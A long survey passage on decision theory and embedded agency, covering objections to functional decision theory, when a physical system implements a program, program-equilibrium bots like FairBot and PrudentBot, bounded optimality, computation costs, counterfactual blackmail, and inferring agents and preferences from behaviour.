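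Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, makes the same objection about blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who will publish a secret, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless the victim pays $1,000. She goes ahead only if she predicts that the victim will pay. If she mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability e, refusers lose $1,000,000e on average, while payers lose $1,000. An FDT agent therefore refuses if e is below 0.1%, even after receiving the blackmail letter. Schwarz replies that the agent is already being blackmailed, so it can no longer choose to avoid blackmail. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

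Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT on the grounds that its agents end up with more utility. Schwarz answers that this depends on whom we compare. Among people who have received the letter, those who pay do better. Over a whole life, FDT agents may do better because they rarely receive one, but not in a world where somebody punishes them for using FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim to "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, and not on how it decides. They admit they can't yet define fairness formally. Fairness looks much like process irrelevance applied to policies instead of single acts, so the defence of FDT relies on part of the black-box view.

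Schwarz's own counterexample depends on who else computes the function. A man is deciding whether to have children and knows that having them would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. FDT therefore recommends that he have children, although he already exists and nothing he does can change that.

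Changing what the agents want can also make them cooperate without FDT. If each player in the game against a copy values the sum of the two payoffs, cooperating is worth 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p to a CDT agent and defecting is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Schwarz suggests that evolution may have done this with us, and says he would build an agent for our world the same way. Such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which he thinks practically never arises.

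### Which function a machine computes

MacAskill points out that a predictor needn't compute anything like the agent's function. For example, Scots might tend to take one box and the English both, and the predictor might just look up where people come from. FDT treats this prediction as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. He thinks this undermines the theory, because the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. Several readers replied that taking both boxes is right here, since the choice doesn't change where someone comes from. That seems correct, and it fits the difference between the predictor and the parasite.

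It does not settle the cases in between. MacAskill imagines making something like the parasite gradually more complicated until it is a full predictor. At some point a tiny physical change would switch FDT's advice from taking two boxes to taking one. Demski answers that every theory that maximizes expected utility has such switches. But these are normally harmless, because the two options are almost equally good where the advice changes. If computing the agent's function is a yes-or-no matter, the value of taking one box could instead jump by hundreds of thousands of dollars. FDT can avoid the jump only if subjunctive dependence comes in degrees, which again requires a notion of similarity.

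MacAskill's main objection is that there may be no fact about which function a machine computes. He compares an ordinary calculator with one from a foreign country that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. For 6288 + 1048 it shows −7336. It might compute the sum and then take the negative, or people there might write positive numbers with a minus sign, in which case it computes exactly what ours does. MacAskill thinks that there are only two physical processes here, and that whether they run the same algorithm depends on how we choose to read the symbols. If so, FDT's recommendations also depend on that choice.

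FDT may not need to settle which reading of this pair of calculators is right. If the sum had come out as 7337, ours would have shown 7337 and the foreign one −7337, so the displays depend on the same fact under either reading. One reader of MacAskill's post made a similar point about a simulation that prints its answers in French. The relevant question is which printed answer leads the predictor to fill the box, and physical facts about the predictor settle that.

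The objection is harder to answer if we can map physical states to computational ones in any way we like. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary object would then implement every finite automaton, a simple model of a computer that steps through a limited number of states. For example, suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B. A rock is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, so we can call its conditions in four successive minutes r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄. If we define A as "r₁ or r₃" and B as "r₂ or r₄", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, as the automaton does. For an automaton with inputs and outputs, Putnam concluded that any object with the right inputs and outputs implements it, whatever happens inside the object. There would then be no fact about an agent's decision process beyond its policy.

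MacAskill applies the worry to FDT. If some process in the US economy happened to match the agent's algorithm under some mapping, the agent would have to suppose that the economy changed along with its choice.

The philosopher David Chalmers replied to Putnam in a 1996 paper, *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock actually did, but Chalmers requires a mapping to hold also for states the object might have been in and inputs it might have received. He found this requirement still too weak, because a rock with a clock and a dial attached could meet it for any automaton without inputs. He therefore considers automata whose states have many parts, and requires each part to correspond to a separate part of the object and to affect the other parts as the program specifies. Very few objects have the causal structure to run a particular complicated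 program in this sense, though one object may still run several programs.

Chalmers's conditions rule out the rock, and they rule out the economy unless it really is organized like the agent. They don't settle which of the two readings of the foreign calculator is right, because the readings agree about everything inside it and differ only in what the minus sign means. They also separate machines that FDT needs to group together. Two calculators of different designs have different internal structures, as do the two programs for the robot vacuum cleaner, and a predictor's model can be accurate without copying the agent part by part. The conditions determine whether a machine runs a program that we have already described, but somebody still has to decide how detailed the description should be.

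### Supposing that a function had a different output

If an FDT agent's function outputs "cooperate", the agent has to suppose a mathematical falsehood to work out what would happen if it defected, as in the five-and-ten problem. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they have no satisfactory account of how to reason from such a supposition. They observe that mathematicians reason about unproven conjectures, some of which must be false.

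Schwarz doubts that such suppositions make sense in FDT. When mathematicians suppose something false, they accept whatever follows from it, and everything follows from a contradiction. If FDT in fact outputs "one box", then the supposition that it outputs "two boxes" would imply that the opaque box is empty, that it is full, and that it contains a round square. The five-and-ten agent went wrong in much the same way. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help, because the agent must remain certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the supposition is false.

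Schwarz also asks whether we can suppose that FDT gives a different answer to one problem while its answers to other problems stay the same. If we can't, FDT could recommend an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another. The blog post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* raises the question for near-copies, asking whether the algorithm of Claude Opus 4.7, a language model, would have a different output if that of its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, did. According to the post, there is no apparent way to answer.

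Schwarz questions why the supposition has to be mathematically false. The agent could suppose that it is the kind of agent that cooperates in this game, which is possible. Kocurek develops this idea in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024). "The number of planets" can mean the number eight, which could not have been seven, or however many planets there are, which could have been seven. Similarly, "the agent's decision function" can mean the particular function that the agent in fact runs, whose outputs can't vary, or whichever function the agent runs, which could have been a different one. Kocurek argues that the second reading makes the supposition possible and still gives FDT's usual answers, including taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

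On his analysis, an agent faces impossible suppositions only if it is certain which function it runs and would remain certain whatever output it supposed. Few people have that certainty about themselves, but a program that can read its own source code might.

The second reading has a drawback in the game against a copy. If the agent supposes that it runs some other program, it must also suppose that the copy runs that program. Otherwise, the supposition leaves out the change in the copy's action. Yudkowsky and Soares rejected a similar variant of FDT, in which the agent imagines using a different function, for this reason. The agent would have to imagine that everyone who predicts it makes the matching change, so it would still need to know what depends on its decision.

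For agents that are certain of their function, Kocurek proposes treating an impossible supposition as a change in what some words mean. The theorist's own logic stays the same, so the probabilities remain consistent. He accepts that people consider only a few of the possible reinterpretations, and that which ones are reasonable depends on context.

### Programs that read each other's code

If the players can read each other's source code, they don't have to infer which process the other runs. The simplest such player cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise, even if the only difference is one blank space.

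Barasz, Christiano, Fallenstein and colleagues designed less fragile players in a 2014 paper, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. One of them, FairBot, searches for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Two FairBots cooperate because of Löb's theorem, even if different people wrote them in different ways. Let P be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". If P is provable, and both searches are long enough, each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so each cooperates and P is true. The formal system can carry out this reasoning itself, so by Löb's theorem P is provable, and both cooperate. Löb's theorem also made the five-and-ten agent take the smaller bill, but here it gives both players 2 instead of the 1 they would get if both defected.

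FairBot also cooperates with the machine that always cooperates, where it could have had 3. PrudentBot, another of their players, cooperates only if it can prove two things: that the opponent will cooperate with it, and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. For the second proof it may also assume that the formal system is consistent. The payoffs to the program on the left are:

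| | Always cooperates | Always defects | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Neither program has to reason about what would happen if a function had a different output, because neither compares its own options. Their designers did that for them. The programs need the opponent's complete code, assurance that the opponent runs it, and a formal system in which to reason about it. Someone must also have specified which output counts as cooperating, so the question about the foreign calculator does not arise. Without the code, an agent would need other evidence of how similar its opponent is.

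### Which programs a universe runs

In infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021), Vanessa Kosoy tries to define when a universe runs a program, without having to choose a mapping from physical states to symbols. Each of an agent's hypotheses covers the outputs of programs and the physical state of the world together. A hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so it can leave a program's output entirely open. Roughly, the universe runs a program if a different output would have required a different physical state.

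A stripped-down example has one program, R, whose output is 0 or 1, and a screen that shows "1". Under one hypothesis, the screen displays R's output, so the possible combinations are

(R = 0, screen "0") and (R = 1, screen "1")

Given a screen that shows "1", R can't have output 0, so this universe runs R. Under another hypothesis, somebody painted a "1" on the screen, and the combinations are

(R = 0, screen "1") and (R = 1, screen "1")

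The screen would look the same whatever R's output was, so nothing here shows that the universe runs R. This distinguishes an accidental match from a copy. By the same test, the foreign calculator runs both the sum and its negative, because its display determines both, and we don't have to decide what the minus sign means. Putnam's rock runs neither if its condition would have been the same whatever the sum was.

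However, the hypothesis already specifies what would have been the same. If R's output is 1, both hypotheses predict a "1" on the screen, so the agent can't tell which is right by looking at the screen. The agent has to rely on other evidence or on its prior, which favours simpler hypotheses. The hypotheses must also leave R's output open, even though it is a mathematical fact. If they allowed only the combination (R = 1, screen "1"), no other output would be compatible with the screen, and even a painted "1" would count as running R.

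An agent of this kind starts with its own source code and looks for the places where the universe runs it. Its choice then applies to every copy, so it can cooperate with a copy of itself. Kosoy's agent needs its own code, a list of programs, a space of physical states and a prior that connects the programs to the states. Its values must also be about which programs run, and they must meet a condition that many people would reject, which is that running one more program can never be bad in itself, even if the program simulates somebody in pain.

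## A machine not yet built: choosing a decision process from outside

An engineer who has built a robot but hasn't yet written its program can avoid some of the difficulties the robot would face. Like the outside evaluator in Leong's reply to Demski, she can compare agents that choose in different ways. In the five-and-ten problem, she can compare a program that returns 5 with one that returns 10. These are different programs, so she never has to suppose that a program returns something it doesn't. The robot would get $5 with the first and $10 with the second, so she installs the second.

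She can treat other problems the same way. For each policy, she works out how well a robot with that policy would do, then installs a program that produces the best policy. In Newcomb's problem, she installs a program that takes one box. If she is programming two identical machines to play the prisoner's dilemma against each other, she installs one that cooperates.

CDT differs from EDT and FDT on what the robot should do in Newcomb's problem, but all three recommend that the engineer program it to take one box. CDT recommends this because the predictor examines the robot after she has programmed it, so her choice of program causes the prediction. This reasoning assumes that nobody has predicted which program she will install.

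### Fair problems

Ranking policies is enough as long as any two programs with the same policy get the same expected payoff. If their expected payoffs differ, no single score for the policy can be right for both. Yudkowsky and Soares use nearly this condition when they restrict their defence of FDT to fair problems, though they also require the agent's beliefs to be accurate and the outcome not to depend on its behavior in other problems. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard, because the predictor doesn't care how or why an agent takes one box, so long as it does so predictably. A predictor who scanned the agent's brain and punished it for following CDT would be unfair. So would a mind reader who paid $1,000,000 to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because the payment depends on behavior in a different problem.

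The engineer's own beliefs have to be accurate, but the robot's false beliefs don't distort her ranking, because their effects already show up in what the robot does. She can also handle the mind reader by ranking policies that cover both problems.

Yudkowsky and Soares had trouble making "fair" precise because of games in which somebody keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who takes the same action as the copy. The FDT agent always loses, while agents that follow other theories may win. To be fair to FDT, they would look at how a CDT agent does against a copy of a CDT agent, but they don't know how to convert problems like this in general. The engineer doesn't need to, because the payoff depends only on the player's action. She finds out what the copy does and installs a program that does something else.

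The forum post *Decisions are not about changing the world* replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that we can avoid the question of fairness by listing the possible worlds. In its example, a predictor gives $100 to every agent except those that use a certain decision theory, and on another occasion it may exclude those that use a rival theory instead. An agent that switched each time to a theory the predictor rewards would always get the money. An engineer who knows about both occasions in advance would do well to build a robot that switches, provided that it can tell them apart. But she is then choosing among ways of deciding instead of policies, so she has given up ranking policies alone.

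### A machine that overheats

Fairness can also fail when nobody inspects the agent. The following example builds on Soares and Fallenstein's remark about agents that overheat, but the machines and numbers are invented.

A factory needs a machine to sort 1,000 chocolates a day into boxes by shape. A chocolate in the right box is worth 10 cents, and a melted or wrongly sorted one is worth nothing. Program A looks up the camera image in an enormous table. Program B works out the geometry of each chocolate from scratch. Both take one second per chocolate and never make a mistake, so they have the same policy. But program B makes the processor so hot that a tenth of the chocolates melt as they go past.

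Program A: 1,000 × $0.10 = $100

Program B: 900 × $0.10 = $90

A ranking of policies can't distinguish the two, and this can lead to a bad choice. Suppose the table doesn't fit in the machine's memory, and the only alternative to program B is program C, which looks only at the outline of each chocolate. Program C runs cool but puts 4% of the chocolates in the wrong box, so it earns $96. Program B makes no mistakes, so it ranks above program C when only their outputs are compared, but it earns $6 less.

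The heat affects the chocolates without changing any of the machine's outputs. If it slowed the machine down or stopped it, the outputs would change, and the black-box view could account for the heat. We could count heat as another output, and then programs A and B would have different policies. But if a policy has to include everything the processor does to its surroundings, choosing a policy is not much different from choosing a process.

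### Choosing the best program for a machine

Russell and Subramanian argue in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that a designer should look for the best program, because programs are what designers control. Let M be the machine, E the environments it might face, each with a probability, and V the expected utility of the outcome.

Perfect rationality: choose the policy f with the highest V(f, E)

Bounded optimality: choose the program l that M can run with the highest V(l, M, E)

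In chess, the best policy can differ from the best program a machine can run. Some policy has the best expected score in tournament games against grandmasters, but Russell and Subramanian claim that no program on a personal computer could play it. A program that searched every line of play to the end would choose the right move but lose on time, because it might take 10^50 times too long. A machine with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^67,108,864 different programs. Far fewer of them play legal chess, and at least one of those has the best expected score. That program is bounded-optimal, though Russell and Subramanian say they can't yet identify it.

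They solve some simpler problems exactly. A mail sorter has to read the address on each letter and choose a bin before the next letter arrives. It can run several procedures, each with a known run time and a known quality, meaning the expected reward for acting on its answer. If the deadline is fixed, the best program runs the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If the reward falls by c for every second of run time, the best program runs the procedure with the highest value of quality − c × run time.

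A random deadline is harder. In one of their examples, the procedures have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The 7-second procedure finishes in time with probability 0.3, and the 5-second one with probability 0.5:

7 seconds: 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21

5 seconds: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

So if the designer can install only one procedure, she shouldn't choose the most accurate one. Running all three, from fastest to slowest, and using the best answer available at the deadline is also worth 0.25.

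The statistician I. J. Good had earlier proposed taking into account the time and effort of thinking, separately for each decision. Russell and Subramanian object that finding the best way to think about a decision also takes computation, often more than the decision itself. A designer avoids this problem by doing the work once, in advance, for all the situations the program may encounter, and their theory doesn't count the time this takes her.

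But bounded optimality doesn't distinguish between the two chocolate sorters. Russell and Subramanian define a program's value as the value of the policy it produces on the designer's machine, where the policy includes the timing of each output. Programs A and B give the same outputs at the same times, so they have the same value. The theory limits the designer to policies that her machine can produce, but it keeps the process-irrelevance assumption.

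### Charging for computation

Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, drop that assumption. In their theory, the decision maker chooses a Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a program, and utility depends on the machine's complexity as well as its output. With s for the state of the world, t for the input and M for the machine:

EU(M) = Σ P(s, t) · u(s, t, output of M, complexity of M)

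Complexity can mean running time, memory, the size of the program or how hard the program is to find. Halpern and Pass deliberately leave the choice open, so we can use it to mean heat. Program A is then worth $100 and program B is worth $90.

In their main example, the agent gets $1,000 for correctly saying whether a number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer and gets $1 for saying "pass". Without a computer, many people would pass on all but the easy numbers. The best program depends on how the numbers are chosen. About one in 27 of the numbers below 2^40 is prime, so if somebody picks one of these numbers at random, a program that answers "not prime" without looking at it earns about $925 on average. If primes and non-primes are equally likely, the same program earns nothing on average, which is worse than always passing.

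Whether a number is prime is a mathematical fact, and so is how long a program takes to run. An agent that doesn't know these facts has to assign some probability to claims that can't be true. Halpern and Pass therefore allow "impossible" states, such as one in which a prime number isn't prime.

Their theory can also put a value on information that helps only with computation. Suppose a secret worth $1,000,000 is in a safe, the combination is 40 binary digits long, and the agent has time to try 2^20 combinations. The chance of opening the safe is one in 2^20, which makes the attempt worth about 95 cents. Somebody then offers to reveal the first 20 digits. These digits contain no information about the secret, so by the usual measure of the value of information they are worth nothing. But once the agent knows them, only 2^20 combinations remain, and it is certain to open the safe.

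All this requires the decision maker to have probabilities for what each program will do and how much computation it will use. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), the companion work on games, acknowledges that calculating these probabilities also takes computation, possibly a lot. As with bounded optimality, the theory doesn't count some of the thinking that somebody has to do.

### When the designer chooses

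Halpern and Pass point out that when computation lowers an agent's utility, it matters whether an agent asked if a number is prime chooses its program before or after seeing the number. If it chooses afterward, one of two trivial programs is correct, either the one that always answers "prime" or the one that always answers "not prime". Both use almost no computation, though the agent may not know which to pick. If it has to choose beforehand, there may be no program that does well on every number with little computation. If computation didn't affect utility, the timing wouldn't matter, because one program that could test any number would do as well as a program chosen after seeing the number.

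Timing can matter even with unlimited computing power. In a problem Soares and Fallenstein call counterfactual blackmail, a program has made a fortune on the stock market. A researcher gets hold of its source code and can predict it perfectly. He has written a virus that would crash the market and cost him and the program at least $150 million each. Once he releases the virus, the program has a day to stop it by sending him $100 million. He doesn't like risk, so he releases it only if he is confident that the program will pay.

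| | A program that pays | A program that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Before the researcher decides | Loses $100 million | Loses nothing, because he never releases the virus |
| After he has released the virus | Loses $100 million | Loses $150 million or more |

A designer who chooses before the researcher decides should build a program that refuses to pay. CDT recommends this too, although a CDT agent that finds the virus already released will pay. The designer and the agent care about the same money and calculate correctly, but they choose at different times. Even if the researcher's predictions were imperfect and the damage was exactly $150 million, a program that refuses would still be better unless he released the virus against such programs more than two-thirds of the time.

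Soares and Fallenstein conclude that an agent should do what the best policy prescribes for whatever it observes. Theories that work this way are called updateless, because the agent picks its policy before updating on its observations. Schwarz, discussing blackmail letters, questioned whether the agent should still refuse once the threat has arrived. The designer can avoid that dispute, because no threat has arrived when she chooses the agent's decision process.

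The game against a copy gives a similar result if we ask when somebody edits the program. Soares and Fallenstein consider an agent that can change its code at time 1, gets copied at time 2, can change its code again at time 3 and plays the prisoner's dilemma against the copy at time 4. The payoffs to the edited machine are:

| | Edit it to cooperate | Edit it to defect |
|---|---|---|
| Before copying, so both machines change | 2 | 1 |
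| After copying, if the other machine cooperates | 2 | 3 |
| After copying, if the other machine defects | 0 | 1 |

At time 1, CDT recommends editing the agent to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the edit. At time 3, it recommends leaving the agent as a defector, because an edit to one machine no longer causes any change in the other.

This is correct for an engineer who opens up only one of the machines at time 3. She can change that machine without changing the other, so she should make it defect. But when the machines edit themselves, both decide what to change by running the same program on the same input, so if one rewrites itself to cooperate, the other does too.

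### Why the agent can't finish the design

If the choice of process is left to a clever agent that can rewrite itself, the agent has a reason to improve the way it decides. But Soares and Fallenstein show that an agent that starts with CDT would make only some of the improvements. It would change itself to do well in problems that begin after the change, but would still do badly in problems that began earlier.

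A variant called retro blackmail illustrates this. The researcher already has the agent's original source code. The agent can still rewrite itself before he decides whether to release the virus, and he takes this into account when predicting whether it will pay. The agent would do best to rewrite itself so that it never pays. The researcher could predict this from the original code, so he would not release the virus.

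A CDT agent doesn't make the change. It reasons that the researcher bases his prediction on the old code, so nothing it does now can affect that prediction. If he expects the agent to pay, he will release the virus anyway, and the change would only turn a loss of $100 million into a loss of $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that such an agent might pay $49 million to prevent the change.

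The engineer who wrote the original code could have prevented all this, because her choice did affect what the researcher would find in it. But her advantage comes only from having chosen earlier. If the researcher had studied her before she wrote anything and worked out what sort of program she would write, the engineer would be in the same position as the agent.

### A program placed in the universe

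In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) formally define the best program to place in a world that will run it. They start from AIXI, which has no limit on computation, so a machine built that way would compute forever and never act. They first limit its time and memory, as in bounded optimality. Then they store its code and memory in the environment, which can read and change them. Finally, they have the environment run the code, as the physical world runs a computer.

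They define the best program, π*, as follows:

π* = the program π₁, at most l bits long, with the highest V(π₁)

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)]

The designer writes π₁ into some part of the world, and πₜ is what that part contains at step t. The sum runs over everything it might contain. ρ is the probability of each possibility given what came before, according to a model of the world. The utility u scores the history so far, and γₜ weights step t. V is the expected sum of these weighted scores from then on. The designer is prepared to write at most l bits, though the program may grow longer once it is running.

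This definition has no actions or observations, and nobody maximizes anything after the program starts. It needs no time limit, because the world determines how fast the program runs. It can also account for overheating if the model includes the effect of heat on chocolate. After the first step, πₜ can cover the whole world, so the utility can depend on the chocolates as well as the program.

Orseau and Ring illustrate the definition with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to simple rules. The designer fills in a small square of the grid, including a pattern they call the agent's "heart". The utility is 1 for every step that the heart survives and 0 after that. Moving patterns called gliders may come in from outside and destroy it. The best pattern for the square is the one whose heart is expected to survive longest. If the square is large enough, that pattern may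 have to learn about its surroundings and react to them. Nothing inside the square needs to represent the utility. The heart may also drift away from its original cells, and the boundary between agent and environment may soon disappear.

The definition doesn't need that boundary later on because, according to Orseau and Ring, only those who define the initial program, such as its programmers, make a genuine choice. After that, the environment's computation on the agent's bits determines what the agent does. They add that the programmers are also part of the environment, so the agent ultimately results from the environment's initial conditions.

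Putting the agent's code in the environment also makes unfairness unavoidable in general. For any agent, there is an environment that gives nothing to an agent with that code and rewards every other agent. No agent can therefore do as well as every other agent in all environments, so the designer needs some view of which environments are likely.

### The gap left for the agent

Demski and Garrabrant object that Orseau and Ring define intelligence by imagining a superintelligent designer who thinks about reality from outside, which an embedded agent can't do. They raise a similar worry about how we pose decision problems, where we look for an agent that takes the right action when we plug it in. To consider plugging in different agents, we must already have divided the universe into an agent and everything else, with a hole where the agent goes, and they call this division "most of the work".

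The editing example supports them. If the engineer edits the program before it is copied, her edit fills two holes, but if she edits it afterwards, her edit fills only one. We can then work out the best program from the payoffs with simple arithmetic. The chocolate sorter supports them too. If the hole is only for a map from images to boxes, the problem leaves out the heat, but if the hole is for a whole running processor, the problem includes it.

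Describing the hole the machine will fill may be most of the work of stating a problem, but most of the work of solving it may remain. In chess, everyone agrees where the computer goes and what counts as a move, but finding the best program for an 8-megabyte machine would still be enormously difficult.

It is less clear what the designer knows that an agent inside the problem can't. Demski and Garrabrant say the agent can't observe how the outcome depends on its action, since it takes only one action and sees only what follows. But the designer can't observe this either. If she installs a program that takes one box, she sees what that robot gets and has to rely on a model for what a robot with a different program would have got. She may be able to test several programs in turn, but a robot that faces the same choice many times can experiment too.

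The agent need not lack any facts about the problem. In the five-and-ten problem, it could imitate the engineer by substituting each answer for its own program, since it is obvious what to replace. The agent would have to replace both programs when facing a copy, but only its own when facing a machine that matches it by accident. The engineer knows which machines will get her program because she installs it. An agent would have to work this out from evidence or be told.

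Unlike the engineer, the agent can't compare programs before one is in the hole. While the engineer compares them, there is no fact yet about the robot's choice for her to discover. When the agent makes the same comparison, the program in the hole is doing the comparing, so a proof about what that program will do can affect the comparison. This is how the five-and-ten agent ended up with the $5. The agent also can't go back and change code that a blackmailer has already read.

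Demski and Garrabrant consider the possibility that there are no correct action counterfactuals, and that we only seem to find them because of how we set up decision problems. They don't think this would remove the puzzle, because intelligent agents in the real world still do something to make their decisions, even when nobody outside has set up a problem with a place for an agent in it.

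## A physical system in which nothing is marked as the agent

In every case so far, someone had already specified which part of the world decides and what its options are. The engineer who compared programs knew which machine would run them and what would count as an output. Now suppose that a system is already running and we have a complete description of its parts, but nobody has labelled an agent, its inputs or its options.

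Even finding the inputs can be hard. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes how Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular electrical wave. A computer connected ten transistors in different ways through a board of programmable switches, scored each circuit by its output and bred new circuits from those that scored well. The target was 25,000 cycles per second, and half of the twenty runs came within 1% of it. But some circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. Their input was apparently radio waves from nearby computers, which they picked up using the board's printed tracks as an aerial and then amplified. The waves stayed steady for the 2 milliseconds that scoring took.

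An oscillator makes its own signal, so a diagram of the intended circuit would show a power supply and an output but no aerial. It would also leave out the experimenters, yet in many of the circuits that didn't oscillate, the output voltage rose when somebody held a hand near the board. Some of the real oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, circuits had worked only while an oscilloscope was measuring them, because it gave them a path to ground. A box around the ten transistors would therefore leave out the aerial, and even a box around the whole board would leave out the oscilloscope.

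### What makes some wiring an agent

Nobody would say that the evolved radio considered its options. The researcher Anna Salamon asked what distinguishes wiring like the radio's from that of an agent that has things it "could" do. She described a type of algorithm that lists the actions it "could" take, estimates the payoff it "would" get from each, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Chess programs work this way, and people roughly do too. Rivers and thermostats don't, though they also change their surroundings.

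A deterministic chess computer, like a river, goes through only one sequence of physical motions. We describe some of these motions as examining a move and others as making one, but the computer was never going to make the moves it rejected. It isn't obvious in what sense it could have made them, or why a machine that considers such moves should do better than one wired differently. These descriptions alone can't explain this, because one could build an algorithm that examines and chooses from any made-up list of actions with made-up payoffs.

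Readers who discussed Salamon's question disagreed about whether her description excludes anything. One argued that it fits a planet, which "could" be elsewhere if other bodies had different masses and which "prefers" the path it follows under gravity. Another replied that we have to look at a system's internal dynamics. An agent evaluates several possible outputs before it produces one, and nothing inside a planet does that. Physicists can calculate the planet's path by minimizing a certain quantity, but the same path is also the best solution to many other problems, so there is no reason to pick one quantity as what the planet prefers.

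The reply seems right about planets and chess computers. But applying it to an unlabelled system requires recognizing an evaluation among moving particles, and another reader said he knew of no precise way to do that. Also, by the reply's standard, a chess program that compares moves is an agent but a giant table that lists the same moves isn't, although the black-box view treats them alike.

### What experiments on inputs and outputs leave open

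Behavior is easier to observe than internal dynamics, but it is weaker evidence. In 1956, W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, described an engineer with a sealed box who can apply any inputs she likes to its terminals and observe its outputs. In one of his examples, a box containing a spring and a heavy wheel responds in exactly the same way as a box containing an electrical circuit, so the engineer can't find out which one she has by experimenting at the terminals.

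A finite experiment may not even reveal the policy. The mathematician Edward Moore proved, also in 1956, that for any machine and any finite experiment, some other machine would give the same outputs during the experiment but behave differently afterward. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that passes a thousand tests might contain a counter that stops it on the next one. To rule this out, the tester needs to know something about the machine's internals, such as an upper limit on its number of states.

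Both results assume that the box has terminals. An engineer who tested only the evolved radio's power supply would have seen the output change without being able to find the cause.

### What a system wants and how well it pursues it

Even if we know a system's inputs, outputs and complete policy, we may not know what it is trying to achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split an agent into a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. An explanation fits the observed policy π if

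p(R) = π

For any policy and any reward function at all, some planner makes this equation true.

Suppose that somebody at a drinks machine always chooses tea over coffee. Here are three explanations:

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the drink with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Anti-rational: takes the drink with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Tea |
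| Indifferent: takes tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Tea |

All three fit perfectly, but which drink we should bring this person depends on which one is true. If she is rational we should bring tea, if she is anti-rational we should bring coffee, and if she is indifferent it doesn't matter. More observations don't help. Suppose we swap the buttons on the machine and she still gets tea. A rational tea-lover would do that, and so would an anti-rational coffee-lover. The indifferent planner fits too, since its policy can be "press whichever button gives tea".

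Choosing the simplest explanation does not settle the matter under Armstrong and Mindermann's measure of simplicity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. The anti-rational explanation is about as simple as the rational one, because a program can turn either into the other by flipping two signs. The indifferent explanation is close to the simplest possible, because any explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy, and the indifferent one contains little else.

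A realistic explanation of a human being is probably longer. In one experiment, people's bids for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic explanation has to count this as a mistake rather than a taste for matching numbers, and do the same for every other bias. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that the realistic explanation is longer, but they don't prove it. They also admit that program length depends on the programming language, and that one could invent a language in which the realistic explanation is the shortest. They conclude that we need assumptions about what people want or how rational they are, and that we can't get these assumptions from observation. Revealed preference theory, for instance, assumes that people choose what they prefer. People presumably share some assumptions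 of this kind, since they often agree about one another's wishes and mistakes.

Looking inside the drinker could rule out one of the three explanations. If the drinker were a robot, we could check whether it compares two numbers before it chooses, which the indifferent planner doesn't do. But suppose it stores −1 for tea and 0 for coffee, and takes the drink with the lower number. It might be an anti-rational robot that stores rewards or a rational one that stores costs. The mechanism is the same in both cases, as with the calculator that displays a minus sign where ours doesn't. To tell which it is, we would need to know more about the robot, such as how the stored numbers affect its other behavior.

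### Treating a system as an agent because it helps

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we can predict a system's behavior in different ways. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about the system's construction. From the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent and predict that it will act to satisfy its desires, given its beliefs. On his view, a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts its behavior well, even if we haven't identified any of its parts as a belief.

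*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, but Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The intentional stance is much easier for a computer that plays the board game Go, because "it wants to win" is short and a mechanical description of the neural network that picks its moves is a huge list of numbers.

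The weakness of this test is that usefulness depends on the observer. As Orseau and colleagues point out, which stance works better depends on what the observer already knows and how efficiently she can apply each one. They make the comparison exact for a given observer by putting it in terms of probability. A "device" is a direct rule from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" is a goal together with a tendency to pursue it, though not perfectly. With D for the average probability that the device hypotheses give to the observed behavior, G for the average probability that the agent hypotheses give to it, and equal prior probabilities for the two kinds,

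P(agent | behavior) = G / (G + D)

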